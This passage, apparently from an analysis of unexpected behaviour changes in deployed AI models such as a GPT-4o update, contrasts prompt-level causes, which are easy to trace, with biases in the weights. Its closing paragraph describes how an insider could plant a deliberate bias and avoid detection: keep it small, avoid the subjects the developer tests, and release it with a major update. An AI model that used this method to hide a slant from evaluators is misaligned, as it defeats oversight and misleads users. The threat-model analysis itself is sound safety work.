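Most of these shifts came from system prompts, product settings or faulty infrastructure, which are easier to investigate than training. Engineers can look up when each change was made, reverse it and see whether the problem disappears. The model's weights stay the same, so random variation between training runs does not affect the comparison. If a slant is in the weights, there is no suspicious sentence to find in a prompt, and going back to an earlier model also removes every legitimate improvement since. Only the GPT-4o update is known to have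 come from training, though the DeepSeek behaviours probably did too.

An insider could make a deliberate bias harder to notice than the accidental faults by keeping it small, avoiding the subjects that the developer tests, and introducing it alongside a major update, when users expect the model to behave differently.
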